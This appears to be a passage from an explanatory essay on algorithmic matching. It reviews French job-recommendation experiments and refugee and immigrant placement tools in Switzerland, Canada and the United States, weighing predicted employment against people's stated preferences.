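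Bied and colleagues tested these ideas in two experiments with the French public employment service. They emailed 102,314 job seekers in March 2022 and 150,000 in June 2023, and about 50,000 in total opened a list of ten vacancies. The researchers randomly varied the software that chose the list.

One ranking scored vacancies by how well they fitted the job seeker's profile and stated wishes, such as occupation, distance and pay. Another scored them using data on past hires. The two rankings differed greatly. On average, the vacancy with the best hiring score ranked 2,027th for fit.

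In the first experiment, the best-performing method took a pool of promising vacancies, kept the half with the highest hiring scores, and sorted those by fit. Job seekers rated these vacancies highest and clicked on them about 15% more often than on vacancies chosen by fit alone. But ranking by hiring score alone did almost as well, so the experiment gives only modest support for combining hiring scores with fit.

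The second experiment added software that predicted hires using job seekers' stated preferences and how likely they were to apply. People applied to its recommendations about twice as often as to those chosen by fit alone. A ranking by predicted applications did about as well. The improvement over the original hiring-based ranking may come partly from better machine learning, because a different method trained only on hires also outperformed that ranking.

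The experiments can't show whether any of these rankings increased employment. They had no control group without recommendations, and very few people got the recommended jobs. The baseline in the second experiment was about four hires per 10,000 recommendations.

The researchers therefore used their model to estimate the benefit to job seekers. The software that combined wishes, applications and hires came closest to the best possible ranking, slightly ahead of the software that predicted applications. This comparison is partly circular, because the estimated chance of being hired was based mainly on the first software's score.

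The results are nevertheless fairly reassuring about using hires as a proxy. When the chance of an application is below 1%, as it was here, $-\ln(1-p_a)$ is almost equal to $p_a$, so ranking by predicted hires is almost the same as ranking by the index. The two rankings would differ more if people often followed recommendations. The index also relies on job seekers judging jobs correctly. If someone applies for a job without knowing that the manager is a bully, the application still counts in the job's favour.

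### Is employment good enough?

Supporters of employment-based matching can reply that work matters a great deal to refugees themselves. Bansak and colleagues note that refugees without work depend on limited public assistance. They also cite a study of 20 European countries in which refugees were about 12% less likely to have a job than comparable migrants, a gap that lasted 10 to 15 years.

The Swiss gain was also spread widely. For almost any length of employment, a larger share of GeoMatch's group than of the comparison group worked at least that long. Bansak and colleagues argue that refugees who didn't know their own circumstances would therefore have reason to prefer the employment prospects under GeoMatch. This answers the concern that a few people got all the benefit, but the argument covers only employment.

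The strength of the reply depends on what the recommender replaces. Switzerland's old procedure chose cantons at random within the quotas, so it took no more account of rents or friends than GeoMatch does. As long as $b$ is below 1, choosing by employment is better on average than choosing at random. Immigrants to Canada choose for themselves and have probably already considered relatives, housing and climate. Advice based on income alone could lead them to give up some of these things, so the tool needs to consider their wishes.

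### Asking people first

The Canadian tool does this by letting users rule out places before it ranks the rest by income. Ferwerda and colleagues suggest asking people either which regions they would refuse or what they want from a place, such as a large city or a mild climate. They also want the tool to tell users that it maximises near-term income, which may not serve their other goals.

Ruling out places protects people from the worst recommendations, but it treats the remaining places as equally acceptable. If Hanna is willing to live in either Easton or Westbrook, the tool still puts Easton first.

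Acharya and colleagues designed a method for official placements that gives preferences more weight. The government sets a minimum $m$ for the average predicted chance of work. In the notation of the placement problem, the final assignment must satisfy

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_{i,g_i} \ge m.$$

Families then choose in random order. Each gets its favourite among the places that have a slot left and still allow the software to reach the minimum by placing everyone else well. If a family has no preference among the places still open to it, the software places it at the end, wherever that helps employment most.

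Suppose the average chance of employment for Amina, Yusuf and Leila must be at least 0.40. Leila chooses first and wants Norton. This is allowed, because sending Amina to Lakeby and Yusuf to Hillam gives an average of exactly 0.40. Amina wants Hillam, but Yusuf would then have to go to Lakeby and the average would be 0.32. She gets her second choice, Lakeby, and Yusuf goes to Hillam. The expected number of jobs is 1.20, compared with 1.40 under the best placement for employment. With a minimum of 0.46, only that placement would be allowed, so their preferences would have no effect.

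The method prevents families from getting a better place by lying about their preferences, though this can fail if families say they have no preference among places only because they know nothing about them. Also, no other assignment that meets the minimum could please one family more without pleasing another less.

Acharya and colleagues applied the method to 561 refugee families who arrived in the United States in 2016, letting each rank ten places.

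| | Predicted employment | Families in one of their top three places |
|---|---|---|
| Low minimum, mostly preferences | 41% | 25% |
| Highest possible minimum | 52% | 15% |

The actual employment rate was 34%. Even the version based mostly on preferences seems to do better, but most of that gain comes from the software placing families who couldn't get one of their ten choices. When families ranked every place, predicted employment was only 36%. The predictions also come from a backtest, so they may be too optimistic.

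Maximising test scores conflicted more sharply with families' preferences, partly because most families wanted the same schools. In a similar simulation with 1,000 kindergarten pupils in Tennessee, 42% got one of their top three schools when the software prioritised preferences, and 10% when it maximised test scores. Average scores were about a fifth of a standard deviation higher in the second case.

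Acharya and colleagues found that more families got a place they wanted when those whose job prospects varied least between towns chose first, because their choices had little effect on employment. But this order could systematically make people from some backgrounds choose last.

### Do people know what they are choosing?

Acharya and colleagues had no stated preferences from the American families, so they inferred them from data on earlier refugees, assuming that people prefer places that similar people seldom leave in the first 90 days. Better data on preferences are still scarce. *Priority Blockers* (2026) tests other matching rules on 329 refugee families, using real data on their employment prospects, but it also had to simulate their preferences. In Germany, Match'In and Re:Match have collected preferences directly from refugees.

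For the average family, the correlation between its inferred preference for a place and its chance of work there was only 0.03. Acharya and colleagues suggest telling families about their job prospects before they choose. Families may not have known those prospects, or they may have cared more about compatriots or better jobs later on. The estimates of both preferences and job prospects also contain errors, which would push the correlation towards zero.

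There is better reason to doubt that immigrants to Canada know their options. Ferwerda and colleagues cite research suggesting that many choose Toronto because they have heard of nowhere else. If immigrants rule out places before seeing any predictions, they may reject a town only because they haven't heard of it, and the tool will never show it to them. It would make more sense to show them likely incomes, rents and communities first and then ask which places they would accept.

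Better information could also make people's choices more alike. In the American data, the average correlation between two families' preferences was 0.67, while the correlation between their predicted job prospects was 0.75. If families put more weight on those predictions, more of them would probably want the same towns, and fewer would get a place they had ranked highly. In a voluntary system without quotas, they could all move to those towns, which would worsen the job prospects that attracted them.
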